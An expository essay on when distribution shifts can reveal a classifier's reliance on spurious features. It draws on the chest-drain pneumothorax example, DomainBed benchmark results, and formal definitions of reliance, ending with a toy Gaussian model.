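# Necessary and sufficient conditions for a distribution shift to reveal reliance on spurious features

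## The problem and the terms it needs

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. A machine-learning classifier learns its rule from labelled examples, and that rule can score well for the wrong reason. For example, a classifier trained to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) in hospital X-rays may learn to look for the chest tube, or drain, that doctors insert after the diagnosis. This works on the hospital's archive, where the tube accompanies the disease, but it can fail on untreated patients, who have no tube. Researchers call a feature like the tube spurious, or a shortcut, and they usually check whether a classifier relies on one by testing it on data from another source. The test reveals this reliance only if the two sets of data differ in certain ways.

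Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford computer scientist, told the chest-tube story in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) and attributed it to a 2019 study he did not name. The details match *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), which audited a standard image-classification network that another researcher had trained on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, went through the network's errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed belonged to patients without a chest drain. He then labelled each collapsed lung in the test set "drain" or "no drain" and scored the network on each group separately.

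The score was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The classifier reached 0.87 overall, 0.94 on pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 on those without. The overall AUC obscures the poor result on cases without a drain because 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had one. Precision, the share of positive calls that are right, was 0.90 with drains and 0.60 without. The classifier therefore did worse on untreated pneumothoraces, which can kill, than on treated ones, which are usually benign.

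These numbers show a gap by drain status but do not establish that the network used the drain, since the collapses that doctors treat might be larger and easier to see. Later work makes that explanation less likely. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* tested CheXNet, the design that the 2019 classifier reproduces, on other patients and grouped them by the size of the collapse. CheXNet did poorly at every size when patients had no drain, and its score rose with the share of cases that had one. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined a known gap between male and female patients in pneumothorax detection. Drains are not equally common in the two sexes, and the gap was no longer significant once the researchers balanced the data by drain.

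The gap also appears in newer models, though it is not always as large. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) cite one replication on a second collection, CheXpert, and another in six models that learn from images and text together, tested in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025). Their own experiment with one of the six found a smaller gap, with 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for those without. However, some of their drain labels came from another model, and three of the five images they checked by eye were labelled as having no drain when one was present.

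### Terms, with the drain as the example

Accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly. A distribution specifies how often each combination of input and label occurs, and the training distribution is the one that produced the training examples. New examples from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID), and examples from a different distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). A distribution shift is the change from the training distribution to a different one. Switching to a new scanner and moving to a hospital that takes its X-rays before treatment are both distribution shifts, but only the second is sure to change how a drain relates to the diagnosis.

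A core feature has the same relation to the label in every distribution under consideration. The visible edge of the collapsed lung is a plausible example. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data, but its relation to the label can change in another distribution. The spurious association is the relation between a spurious feature and the label in a given distribution.

Not everyone defines spurious features this way. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, defines them by their relevance to the intended task. The water behind a bird is spurious if the task is to recognise the bird, but relevant if the task is to recognise its habitat. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025), the source of the formal question, uses the term "unstable statistical shortcuts".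 The drain is spurious by both definitions. Instability is the more useful criterion for testing, because a test can only measure a difference between distributions.

Ordinary training does nothing to discourage shortcuts. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) chooses, from the classifiers $f$ that a network can represent, the one with the lowest average loss on the $n$ training examples:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

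Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label and $\ell$ the penalty for a wrong answer. The penalty does not depend on which features the classifier uses, so if using drains lowers the average loss, ERM favours a classifier that uses them. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists conditions that make this more likely: the shortcut is easier to learn, or the core feature is noisier. Very large networks are even more prone to relying on the shortcut, because they can memorise the few training examples on which the shortcut fails.

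A classifier that relies on a spurious feature can be more accurate than one that doesn't until the distribution shifts. In the following example, the numbers are invented, except that 80% of patients with a pneumothorax have a drain, as in the 2019 test set. Half of 1,000 X-rays show a pneumothorax, and 10% of the patients without one have a drain for some other reason. A classifier that labels every image with a drain as a pneumothorax and every other image as healthy gets 400 of the first 500 right and 450 of the second 500, for an accuracy of 85%. A second classifier ignores drains and is right 80% of the time on every kind of patient. At a hospital that takes its X-rays before treatment, 10% of patients have a drain whether or not they have a pneumothorax. There, the first classifier gets 50 plus 450 right, so its accuracy falls to 50%, while the second classifier's stays at 80%.

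The first hospital's data would have been enough to find the weakness if someone had recorded which patients had drains. The label and the spurious feature together divide the patients into four groups, and worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on the group where it scores lowest. The drain classifier's worst-group accuracy is zero, even at the hospital where its overall accuracy is 85%, because it misses every pneumothorax without a drain. The other classifier's worst-group accuracy is 80%. Computing these figures requires a record of drains, which CXR14 did not include, so Oakden-Rayner had to go through the images himself.

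Often nobody knows which feature to record. Domain generalization, a branch of machine learning, tries to do without that knowledge. The training data come from several distributions, called domains, such as different hospitals, and the aim is a classifier that does well on a domain absent from training. Many methods look for properties that stay constant across the training domains, in the hope that they will also hold in a new one. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), for instance, seeks features for which the same linear classifier is best in every training domain. CORAL makes the mean and covariance of the features match across domains, and Group DRO gives more weight to domains with larger errors.

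### The DomainBed result

If spurious features do harm, methods of this kind should beat ERM on OOD tests. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) tested this under equal conditions in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. Their testbed, DomainBed, contained seven image datasets, each with several domains; PACS, for example, consists of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. They trained on all but one domain, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for every domain. Each method got 20 random settings per test domain, and they ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

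ERM averaged 67.0% OOD accuracy. CORAL, the best of the eight alternatives, averaged 67.2%, while IRM averaged 66.0% and Group DRO 65.5%. For the conference version, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) increased the number of methods to fourteen. ERM then averaged 66.6% and CORAL led with 67.5%, but no method improved on ERM by more than one point or by a statistically significant amount. Replacing ERM's 18-layer network with the 50-layer version added 3.7 points, far more than any of the other methods did.

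These averages are now somewhat out of date. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports a newer comparison on four of the seven datasets, in which two later methods, Fishr and SAGM, outperform ERM, with SAGM ahead by 2.1 points. IRM trails ERM by more than seven points.

| Method | DomainBed 2020, seven datasets | DomainBed 2021, seven datasets | 2026 comparison, four datasets |
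|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 66.6 | 59.8 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 67.5 | 58.1 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 65.4 | 52.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 64.8 | – |
| Fishr | – | – | 60.8 |
| SAGM | – | – | 61.9 |

All figures are average OOD accuracy in per cent. The last column averages over fewer datasets, so figures are comparable only within a column. In the 2026 comparison, ERM also reaches 61.9%, level with SAGM, when used to train a small transformer instead of the 50-layer network.

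Other recent results are similarly mixed. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports average gains of 2.1 to 4.2 points on three datasets with the body of the network frozen. When the whole network was trained and tested on the photographs in PACS, the paper's method scored 95.0% and ERM scored 95.1%. The paper's explanation is that the photographs resemble images the network had already seen in pretraining, which leaves little room for improvement. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) still calls the strength of ERM a "persistent puzzle" and cites ERM++, a better-tuned ERM whose developers report that it beat all recent methods on DomainBed. It is therefore no longer safe to claim that nothing beats ERM by more than a point. But the gains over ERM are small compared with the 30 points that separate the two classifiers in the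 hospital example, and IRM, which aims most directly at unstable associations, is not among the leading methods.

### Two explanations

One explanation is that spurious features rarely do harm outside examples built to show the harm. Its main support is accuracy on the line, the pattern in which models with higher ID accuracy also have higher OOD accuracy. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe this explanation as the common interpretation of the pattern and dispute it, arguing that pooling very different OOD examples can produce the pattern by itself. If the explanation is right, practitioners can improve OOD accuracy by training a better model in the ordinary way.

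The other explanation is that the tests are at fault. A benchmark can change the images a great deal but leave the spurious association intact, in which case a classifier loses no accuracy by relying on it. Salaudeen and colleagues take this view, and their audit supports it for most of the popular benchmarks they examined. Zhu and colleagues make the related argument that a single classifier does well in every domain of the standard image benchmarks, so ERM loses little by pooling the data.

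Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made part of this point in 2020, when they noted that in six of their seven datasets the domain changes the images but probably not the mapping from image to label. The exception is Colored MNIST, a synthetic set of handwritten digits whose colour correlates with the label to a different degree in each domain. Their results hint that this difference matters. In the 2021 version, when they chose each method's settings with data from the test domain, IRM scored 67.7% on Colored MNIST and ERM 57.8%, but IRM was behind ERM on each of the other six datasets. When they chose the settings with data from the training domains, IRM's advantage on Colored MNIST shrank to half a point, presumably because settings that exploit colour score well on that data. This evidence is limited because it comes from one toy dataset, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept selection on the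 test domain as a valid way to benchmark.

Neither explanation rules out the possibility that the methods fail to remove the shortcut as their designers intended. If they do fail, they will not beat ERM even on a perfect test. Zhu and colleagues cite theoretical work by Rosenfeld and others (2021), which concludes that IRM and its relatives do not fundamentally improve on ERM.

Average OOD scores cannot show whether a shortcut is harmless, because a harmful one can produce the same scores if the test never disturbs it. Suppose the second hospital in the example had differed from the first only in its scanner, that the scanner affected neither classifier, and that drains were as common as before among patients with and without the disease. The drain classifier would have scored 85% again and its rival 80%, and anyone reading the results would have picked the drain classifier as more robust.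 An OOD score can count as evidence for or against reliance on a spurious feature only if we know which distribution shifts would make that reliance reduce accuracy, and how large those shifts must be.

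## What it means to rely on a spurious feature and to reveal the reliance

The drain classifier in the example relies on the drain at both hospitals, which helps it at the first and hurts it at the second. Reliance depends only on the classifier, but whether it is harmful also depends on the distribution.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, measured this on Amazon product reviews. They trained BERT, a language model, to predict from a review's text whether it had collected enough "helpful" votes. They set the vote threshold so that 30% of positive reviews and 70% of negative ones counted as helpful, which meant the star rating also predicted the label. Then they tested the same network on sets of reviews with other percentages. Its accuracy fell steeply as helpfulness shifted towards the positive reviews, and once 80% of those counted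 as helpful it did worse than guessing. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports a similar pattern on Colored MNIST, where the baseline methods kept high accuracy in two domains but did badly in the one where colour has the opposite relation to the label.

### Two definitions of reliance

The direct way to find out whether a classifier uses the drain is to remove the drain from the image, change nothing else and see whether the answer changes. Veitch and colleagues turn this into a definition. They write $Z$ for the variable that should not matter, and $X(z)$ for the input that would have arisen if $Z$ had taken the value $z$ and everything else had stayed as it was. A classifier $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if, on almost every input,

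$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all values } z, z'.$$

A classifier relies on the spurious feature $Z$ in the counterfactual sense if editing $Z$ while holding the core features fixed changes its output.

Ordinary data never contain both versions of an input, since each patient either had a drain at the time of the X-ray or did not. A statistical definition avoids the problem because it needs only a record of who had one. In the statistical sense, a classifier relies on $Z$ if its outputs depend on $Z$ among examples with the same label:

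$$P(f(X) \mid Z=1, Y=y) \neq P(f(X) \mid Z=0, Y=y) \quad \text{for some label } y.$$

The comparison must be restricted to one label because patients with a pneumothorax are more likely to have a drain. Across all patients, even a perfect classifier's output is therefore correlated with the drain. Oakden-Rayner compared cases within one label by splitting the collapsed lungs into "drain" and "no drain".

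The two definitions can give different results. Suppose a classifier detects every large collapse, misses every small one and does not use drains. Doctors mostly drain large collapses, so suppose also that 90% of drained collapses are large, compared with 30% of undrained ones. The classifier then detects 90% of drained collapses and 30% of undrained ones. It relies heavily on drains by the statistical definition but not by the other, because erasing the drain from an image would never change its answer. This is why it mattered that CheXNet did poorly on undrained collapses of every size.

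Veitch and colleagues work out when invariance under edits guarantees a form of statistical independence from $Z$. An invariant classifier can use only the part of the input that $Z$ does not influence. If the label causes the input, as a disease causes the appearance of an X-ray, and this part is unrelated to $Z$ among examples with the same label, then the classifier's output must also be unrelated to $Z$ among those examples. The theorem does not apply to the imaginary classifier because doctors choose whom to drain by the size of the collapse, so the drain is related to a part of the image that it does not influence. Veitch and colleagues name this kind of dependence as the main limitation of their work.

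The theorem's condition also depends on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. Readers vote on a review after reading it, so in that case the review (the input) causes the votes (the label). If a common cause also links $Z$ to the label (book reviewers might be both more cheerful and more generous with votes), an invariant classifier's output is unrelated to $Z$ across all examples, and comparing outputs within one label is no longer the right test.

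A clean statistical result doesn't prove invariance either. The statistical definition compares whole groups, while an edit compares two versions of one input, and changes in opposite directions can cancel out within a group. In practice, models with less statistical dependence often also change their predictions less under edits. In one experiment, Veitch and colleagues planted a marker in common words in some reviews, turning "the" into "thexxxxx", so that the marker was associated with the review score. They trained networks with a penalty on statistical dependence and then switched the marker in each test review. The predicted label changed in only 1.4% of reviews with the penalty that suited the causal structure, compared with 2.8% at best with the unsuitable penalty.

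More recent work uses the statistical comparison as an easy first screen and then edits the inputs to confirm reliance. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, looked for shortcuts in BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, after training both on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). The word "never" is associated with contradiction in MNLI, with an odds ratio of 2.86, but this doesn't show that a model uses the word. They therefore took the pairs in which a cue is present but the true label is not the one it suggests, and checked whether the model still predicted the suggested label more often than it did without the cue. Because a confounder could also produce that excess, they had a language model rewrite sentences to remove the cue and keep the meaning. They counted a cue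 as exploited only if removing it significantly lowered the probability of the suggested label.

Nine of ten cues passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa, although both were trained on the same data. The method depends on the quality of its rewrites, which a second language model checked, and both classifiers are small by current standards. Still, the difference between their results is a good reason to distinguish a spurious association in the data from a model's reliance on it.

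### Three senses of "reveal"

A test on new data might reveal reliance in any of three senses. The classifier may be less accurate OOD than ID (a drop), it may score lower than a classifier that uses only core features (a deficit), or models with higher ID accuracy may have lower OOD accuracy (a reversal).

The deficit needs a standard of comparison. The full-feature predictor, $f_{\text{full}}$, is the classifier with the highest ID accuracy when it may use core and spurious features alike. The core-only predictor, $f_{\text{core}}$, is the best classifier that uses core features alone. For Salaudeen and colleagues, whose conditions are the subject here, a shift reveals reliance if

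$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f_{\text{full}}) < \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f_{\text{core}}).$$

They call a pair of ID and OOD distributions well-specified if it satisfies this inequality and misspecified if it does not. Stanford HAI describes a misspecified benchmark as one where models that use every correlation in the training data still do well.

An example with invented numbers shows that drop, deficit and reversal are distinct. At the training hospital, half of the X-rays are clear enough that the lung always gives the correct diagnosis. The other half are faint, and on those the lung gives the correct diagnosis 60% of the time. The drain gives the correct diagnosis for 90% of patients, whether the image is clear or faint. The full-feature predictor uses the lung on clear images and the drain on faint ones. The core-only predictor always uses the lung, and a third classifier uses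 only the drain. Hospital A has the same mix of images, but the drain is correct for only 70% of patients there. Hospital B has a better scanner, so 90% of its images are clear, and the drain is correct for 50% of patients, no better than chance.

| | Training hospital | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of clear images | 50 | 50 | 90 |
| Drain gives the right answer | 90 | 70 | 50 |
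| Accuracy of the full-feature predictor | 95 | 85 | 95 |
| Accuracy of the core-only predictor | 80 | 80 | 96 |
| Accuracy of the drain-only classifier | 90 | 70 | 50 |

All figures are per cent.

At Hospital A, the full-feature predictor drops by ten points but remains ahead of the core-only predictor, so there is a drop without a deficit. But a researcher who tested only the drain-only classifier and the core-only predictor would have found a reversal, because the drain-only classifier falls from 90 to 70 while the core-only predictor stays at 80.

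At Hospital B the full-feature predictor scores 95% again, so its accuracy alone shows no change. But the core-only predictor now beats it by one percentage point, which reverses their order at the training hospital although neither has lost accuracy. Comparing the full-feature predictor with the drain-only classifier would not have shown a reversal, because both use the drain and the one that was better at the training hospital is still better.

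A drop is the easiest of the three to measure but the hardest to interpret. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026), which concerns detectors of faked speech, points out that a change of domain degrades almost any model, including one that has learned the right features. Comparing the model with the core-only predictor removes much of this ambiguity, because harder images would lower that predictor's score too. Whether a reversal appears depends on which models the researcher tests. Reversal is the relevant sense in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, where Salaudeen and colleagues search OOD data for subsets on which higher ID accuracy predicts lower OOD accuracy.

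The deficit has its own drawback, because its two predictors are ideals and a researcher's trained network may be neither of them. The inequality therefore describes the pair of distributions rather than any trained network. For example, a network that had learned the core-only rule would lose nothing on a revealing shift. To find out whether a particular network uses the drain, the researcher still has to test it on data with a revealing shift or with edited inputs.

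### The assumptions behind the comparison

Salaudeen and colleagues assume that core and spurious features are both informative about the label and that neither is redundant given the other. If the drain added no information beyond what the lung already shows, using it would not improve predictions, and the full-feature and core-only predictors would be equally good. If the lung were uninformative, the core-only predictor could only guess, and comparing the full-feature predictor with it would mean little.

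Being informative is still not enough to change an answer, as the two classifiers from the previous section show. For the 1,000 patients at the first hospital, combining the finding of the classifier that ignores drains with the drain itself gives the following counts:

| | With pneumothorax | Without | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain, lung looks collapsed | 320 | 10 | pneumothorax |
| Drain, lung looks normal | 80 | 40 | pneumothorax |
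| No drain, lung looks collapsed | 80 | 90 | healthy |
| No drain, lung looks normal | 20 | 360 | healthy |

The finding changes the odds from 32:1 to 2:1 among patients with a drain, but the best guess still follows the drain in every row and is right in 850 of 1,000 cases. The drain classifier is therefore already the full-feature predictor, and an ideal learner with access to both kinds of evidence would do no better. Conversely, a weak spurious feature may change the odds without ever changing the best guess. The full-feature and core-only predictors then give identical answers, so no distribution shift can separate them.

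### Words that are unreliable and necessary

In the examples so far, the classifier could do without the spurious feature. Removing a drain from the image, for instance, does not change the disease. In language tasks, the classifier may need the feature. In MNLI, the word "not" often appears in contradictions, partly because the people who wrote the examples tended to create contradictions by negating the first sentence. A model that answers "contradiction" whenever it sees "not" has learned a shortcut, but it still needs the word to understand English.

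Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate the two kinds of feature with a pair of probabilities. Take a label $y$ and a text made up of a word $w$ and its context $c$. Let $Y_{w}$ be the label the text would have with the word in place, and $Y_{\bar w}$ the label it would have with another word there instead. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the word changes the label:

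$$\mathrm{PN} = P\big(Y_{\bar w} \neq y \mid \text{context } c,\ w \text{ present},\ \text{true label } y\big)$$

The probability of sufficiency is the chance that putting the word into a text with some other label produces the label $y$:

$$\mathrm{PS} = P\big(Y_{w} = y \mid \text{context } c,\ w \text{ absent},\ \text{true label not } y\big)$$

Both are then averaged over contexts. Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as $1 - \mathrm{PS}$. They concede that this definition, taken strictly, makes nearly every word spurious, because context can change the effect of any word. They suggest treating a feature with high PS as non-spurious in practice.

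An irrelevant feature has a low probability of necessity (PN) and a low probability of sufficiency (PS). Replacing Spielberg's name in "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" leaves the review positive, and adding his name to a bad review does not make it positive. A necessary feature has high PN and low PS. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022) gives negation as an example. "I don't love dogs" contradicts "I love dogs", but "I don't love cats" is neutral towards it. Images have necessary features too. Stripes help to identify a zebra, but pedestrian crossings also have them.

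Editing the feature is a fair test of reliance for "Spielberg" but is misleading for "not". If deleting "not" changes the model's answer, the model may simply have processed the sentence correctly. For necessary features, Joshi and colleagues instead recommend keeping the feature and changing the context so that the label changes. HANS, a set of hand-built sentence pairs, does this for word overlap. The second sentence in each pair uses only words from the first, but follows from it in only some pairs. A model that predicts entailment from word overlap gets the other pairs wrong.

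A weakness of this procedure is that the new context also introduces new features. Joshi and colleagues trained two models on MNLI and tested them on HANS and on high-overlap pairs from MNLI. On the pairs without entailment, RoBERTa-large scored 56.2% on HANS and 93.6% on MNLI, while BERT-base scored 12.9% and 82.5%. Overlap is high in both sets, so reliance on it cannot by itself explain the gap in scores. The correct label for many HANS pairs depends on passives or on adverbs such as "probably", which are rare in MNLI, and the models may have failed on those. The HANS scores alone would have suggested much heavier reliance on overlap than the MNLI scores do.

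The two definitions of reliance can disagree, as Eisenstein (2022) shows with a toy grammar in *Informativeness and Invariance*. Positive sentences about food are split equally between "was delicious" and "wasn't disappointing", and negative ones between "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious", so neither the negation nor the adjective alone predicts the label. A classifier that gets every sentence right answers "positive" for all positive sentences, with or without a negation, so by the statistical definition it does not rely on negation. But inserting or removing a negation always flips its answer, so by the counterfactual definition it does rely on negation, as it does in the ordinary sense of the word.

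Editing the negation alone cannot satisfy the condition "with the core features held fixed", because in this grammar the stable feature is the combination of negation and adjective. A core-only predictor for such a task must read the word "not" as part of that combination, so the concern is only reliance beyond what the correct answer requires. A better edit removes the word and rewrites the sentence to preserve its meaning, as Ravuru and Srivastava did with their cues. The correct answer then stays the same, and a model whose prediction changes was using the word for something other than its meaning.

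### Whether a feature is spurious in itself

Eisenstein disagrees with Gardner and others (2021), who argue that every simple correlation between a single word and a label is spurious in a language task, because context can always reverse a word's effect. On their view, if reviewers happen to like pizza, "pizza" and "amazing" are equally spurious signs of positive sentiment in "the pizza was amazing". Eisenstein responds that it is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza but hard to imagine reviewers who use "amazing" as a complaint. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not. This difference cannot be found from the statistics of one dataset, so Eisenstein concludes that nobody can define spuriousness usefully without knowledge of the subject.

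Knowing the task settles whether a feature is spurious in some cases, and by the task-based definition in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* even a perfect correlation can be spurious. But the task does not settle whether a feature is stable. Suppose that every hospital takes its X-rays after treatment, and that drains are common among the sick and rare among the healthy, at the same rates in every hospital. The drain's relation to the diagnosis is then the same everywhere, so by the definition used here the drain is a core feature. A radiologist would reasonably object that the classifier is meant to find untreated patients. If we therefore add a distribution of patients who do not have drains yet to the set under consideration, the drain becomes spurious.

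A feature can also be spurious under counterfactual invariance but not under stability. Veitch and colleagues describe enthusiastic reviewers who write longer reviews, which readers then find more helpful. If the analyst decides that sentiment should not influence the prediction, an invariant classifier must ignore length too, because sentiment affects length. Yet length may predict helpfulness on every website, in which case a core-only predictor would use it. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant classifier does not always have the best worst-case performance. It does under certain conditions, chiefly that the parts of the text that sentiment influences add nothing to the prediction once the rest of the text and the sentiment are known. Whether a dependence counts as spurious is, in their words, "a problem-specific judgement".

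A feature is spurious relative to a label and a set of distributions, and someone has to choose that set. Eisenstein's guidance is that how often things occur tends to change between domains, while what words mean tends to stay the same. For example, the popularity of pizza varies between groups of reviewers much more readily than the meaning of "delicious" does. For chest X-rays, the corresponding guess is that hospitals differ in how soon they take the image, but that a collapsed lung looks nearly the same at all of them.

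## Why a shift that preserves the association reveals nothing

X-rays from a second hospital may look very different from the training images, but that difference does not help expose a classifier that uses the drain if the drain and the lung together predict the diagnosis in the same way as at the first hospital.

### Test data in which the features never disagree

The simplest case is a test set in which every patient with a collapsed lung has a drain and no healthy patient does. One classifier uses only the drain, another uses only the lung, and each detects its feature without error. They give the same answer on every image, so any score computed from those answers is the same for both, no matter how many images of this kind are added.

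Real test sets usually contain a few exceptions, which limit how far apart two classifiers can be. Two classifiers $f$ and $g$ can differ in accuracy only through the inputs they answer differently, so

$$|\mathrm{acc}(f) - \mathrm{acc}(g)| \le P\big(f(X) \neq g(X)\big).$$

If the drain classifier and the lung classifier disagree on 2% of the test images, their accuracies differ by at most two percentage points, even though one of them does not use the lung at all. A gap of that size is easy to miss in a small test set.

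An example is aligned if the spurious feature points to its true label and conflicting if it points to a wrong one. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) calls these the majority and minority groups, since conflicting examples are usually rare in training data. One of its cases is CelebA, a collection of face photographs. Models trained on it to recognise blond hair typically learn to use the person's gender, because very few of the men are blond. Average accuracy on a new test set with equally few blond men would barely reflect the problem.

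### Accuracy as a sum over groups

Overall accuracy is the accuracy in each group of label and spurious feature, weighted by the group's share of the data. With $Y$ for the label and $Z$ for the spurious feature,

$$\mathrm{acc}(f) = \sum_{y,z} \underbrace{P(Y=y, Z=z)}_{\text{group share}} \; \underbrace{P\big(f(X)=y \mid Y=y, Z=z\big)}_{\text{group accuracy}}.$$

At the hospital where the drain classifier scored 85%, 40% of patients had a pneumothorax and a drain, 10% a pneumothorax only, 5% a drain only, and 45% neither. The classifier is always right about patients with both or neither and always wrong about the rest, so the sum is

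$$0.40 \times 1 + 0.10 \times 0 + 0.05 \times 0 + 0.45 \times 1 = 0.85.$$

At the hospital that takes its X-rays before treatment, the four group accuracies are still 1, 0, 0 and 1, but the shares are now 5%, 45%, 5% and 45%, so overall accuracy is 0.50. The whole fall comes from the change in shares. If a shift changes neither the shares nor a classifier's group accuracies, the classifier keeps exactly its ID score, whatever features it relies on.

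In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) use a similar split to describe shifts in general. They describe each image by a list of attributes, one of which is the label, and assume that a shift changes only how often each combination of attributes occurs. Images with a given combination are then statistically the same in every distribution, so a classifier's accuracy on each combination is fixed, and its overall accuracy can change only if the proportions do. The assumption requires a complete list of attributes, which may be very long. If the list leaves out the scanner, a change of scanner appears as a change in accuracy within combinations.

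Held-out data from the training hospital are the extreme case, because neither part of the sum changes. Yet researchers often use such data to choose a method's settings. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, tracked IRM, CORAL and a third method during training and found that versions of a network with high validation accuracy often did badly in the test domain. They attribute this to the spurious association in the validation data, which raises the validation accuracy of networks that use it. Their finding supports the explanation suggested earlier for IRM's uneven results on Colored MNIST.

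Li and colleagues changed the group shares by pairing each example with one that has similar spurious features but a different label. They balanced both the training and the validation data this way. ERM then reached 69.7% accuracy in the Colored MNIST domain where colour points to the wrong label in 90% of images. The ceiling is 75%, because a quarter of the dataset's labels are flipped at random. The result doesn't show how much balancing the validation data contributed by itself.

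Extra training data can fail for the same reason. In one experiment, *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* adds a Colored MNIST domain in which colour keeps its usual correlation with the label, and the baseline methods' worst-case accuracy remains far below their median accuracy. Adding a domain with the correlation reversed greatly narrows the gap.

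### Why covariate shift cannot put the core-only predictor ahead

The group shares often do change, so the argument has to cover more than the case where they stay fixed. Covariate shift is a change in which inputs occur, while the probability of the label given the whole input stays the same. Write $Q(x)$ for the frequency of input $x$ in the new distribution. A classifier's accuracy there is

$$\mathrm{acc}_Q(f) = \sum_x Q(x)\, P\big(Y = f(x) \mid X = x\big).$$

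The full-feature predictor chooses the most probable label at every input that occurs in training, so each probability in the sum is as large as possible. Covariate shift changes the weights $Q(x)$ but not these probabilities. For any choice of weights, then, $\mathrm{acc}_Q(f_{\text{full}}) \ge \mathrm{acc}_Q(f_{\text{core}})$, even if the images look very different overall.

Among the 1,000 patients from the previous section, the full-feature predictor predicts a pneumothorax when there is a drain, and the core-only predictor predicts one when the lung looks collapsed. A test set of only the X-rays on which the two disagree contains 120 patients with a drain and a normal-looking lung, of whom 80 have a pneumothorax, and 170 with no drain and a collapsed-looking lung, of whom 80 have one. The full-feature predictor is right about 80 of the first group and 90 of the second, or 59% of the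 test set. The core-only predictor is right about the other 41%.

This selection has greatly weakened the spurious association. Among the original patients, 89% of those with a drain had a pneumothorax, compared with 18% of those without. In the new test set, the figures are 67% and 47%. Both predictors have lost accuracy, but the drain is still the better guide on every X-ray in the set. The researcher chose patients by what the X-ray shows, so the probability of a pneumothorax given a particular X-ray is unchanged. Choosing them by diagnosis could have changed it. Salaudeen and colleagues fault benchmarks for lacking shifts in spurious correlations "that harm OOD generalization", because some shifts in these correlations do no harm.

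The argument covers only inputs that can occur in the training distribution. Two predictors may both have the highest possible ID accuracy and still give different answers on an input that never occurs there, and ID accuracy does not show which one is the full-feature predictor. The argument also assumes ideal predictors, but trained networks can fail under covariate shift simply because they are not optimal.

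Even so, it gives a reason to question some criteria for judging benchmarks. *NICO++* (2023) compares its image benchmark with eight others and reports that it has the most covariate shift and the least concept shift, meaning change in how inputs relate to labels. It presents this combination as a sign of superior evaluation. That is reasonable for testing whether a network copes with unfamiliar pictures, but it is close to the opposite of what is needed to expose shortcuts, because low concept shift removes the kind of change that could make an ideal shortcut user do worse than a model that doesn't use the shortcut.

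### A severe shift that favours the shortcut

A small model with invented numbers shows how misleading the comparison can become. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The core feature $C$ and the spurious feature $Z$ are noisy measurements of it:

$$C = \mu_C Y + \varepsilon_C, \qquad Z = \mu_Z Y + \varepsilon_Z,$$

where the two noise terms are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The full-feature predictor answers with the sign of $\mu_C C + \mu_Z Z$, which gives the more reliable measurement more weight. Its accuracy is $\Phi\big(\sqrt{\mu_C^2 + \mu_Z^2}\big)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. The core-only predictor answers with the sign of $C$ and has accuracy $\Phi(\mu_C)$.

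Suppose the core mean $\mu_C$ is 1 and the spurious mean $\mu_Z$ is 2. The full-feature predictor then uses the sign of $C + 2Z$ and is right 98.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for the core-only predictor. A bad scanner could blur the edge of the lung, halving the core mean to 0.5 without changing the spurious feature. For a positive example, the average of $C + 2Z$ would then fall only from 5 to 4.5, while its standard deviation would stay at $\sqrt{5}$.

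| | Training distribution | Core mean halved |
|---|---|---|
| Full-feature predictor | 98.7 | 97.8 |
| Core-only predictor | 84.1 | 69.1 |

All figures are accuracy in per cent.

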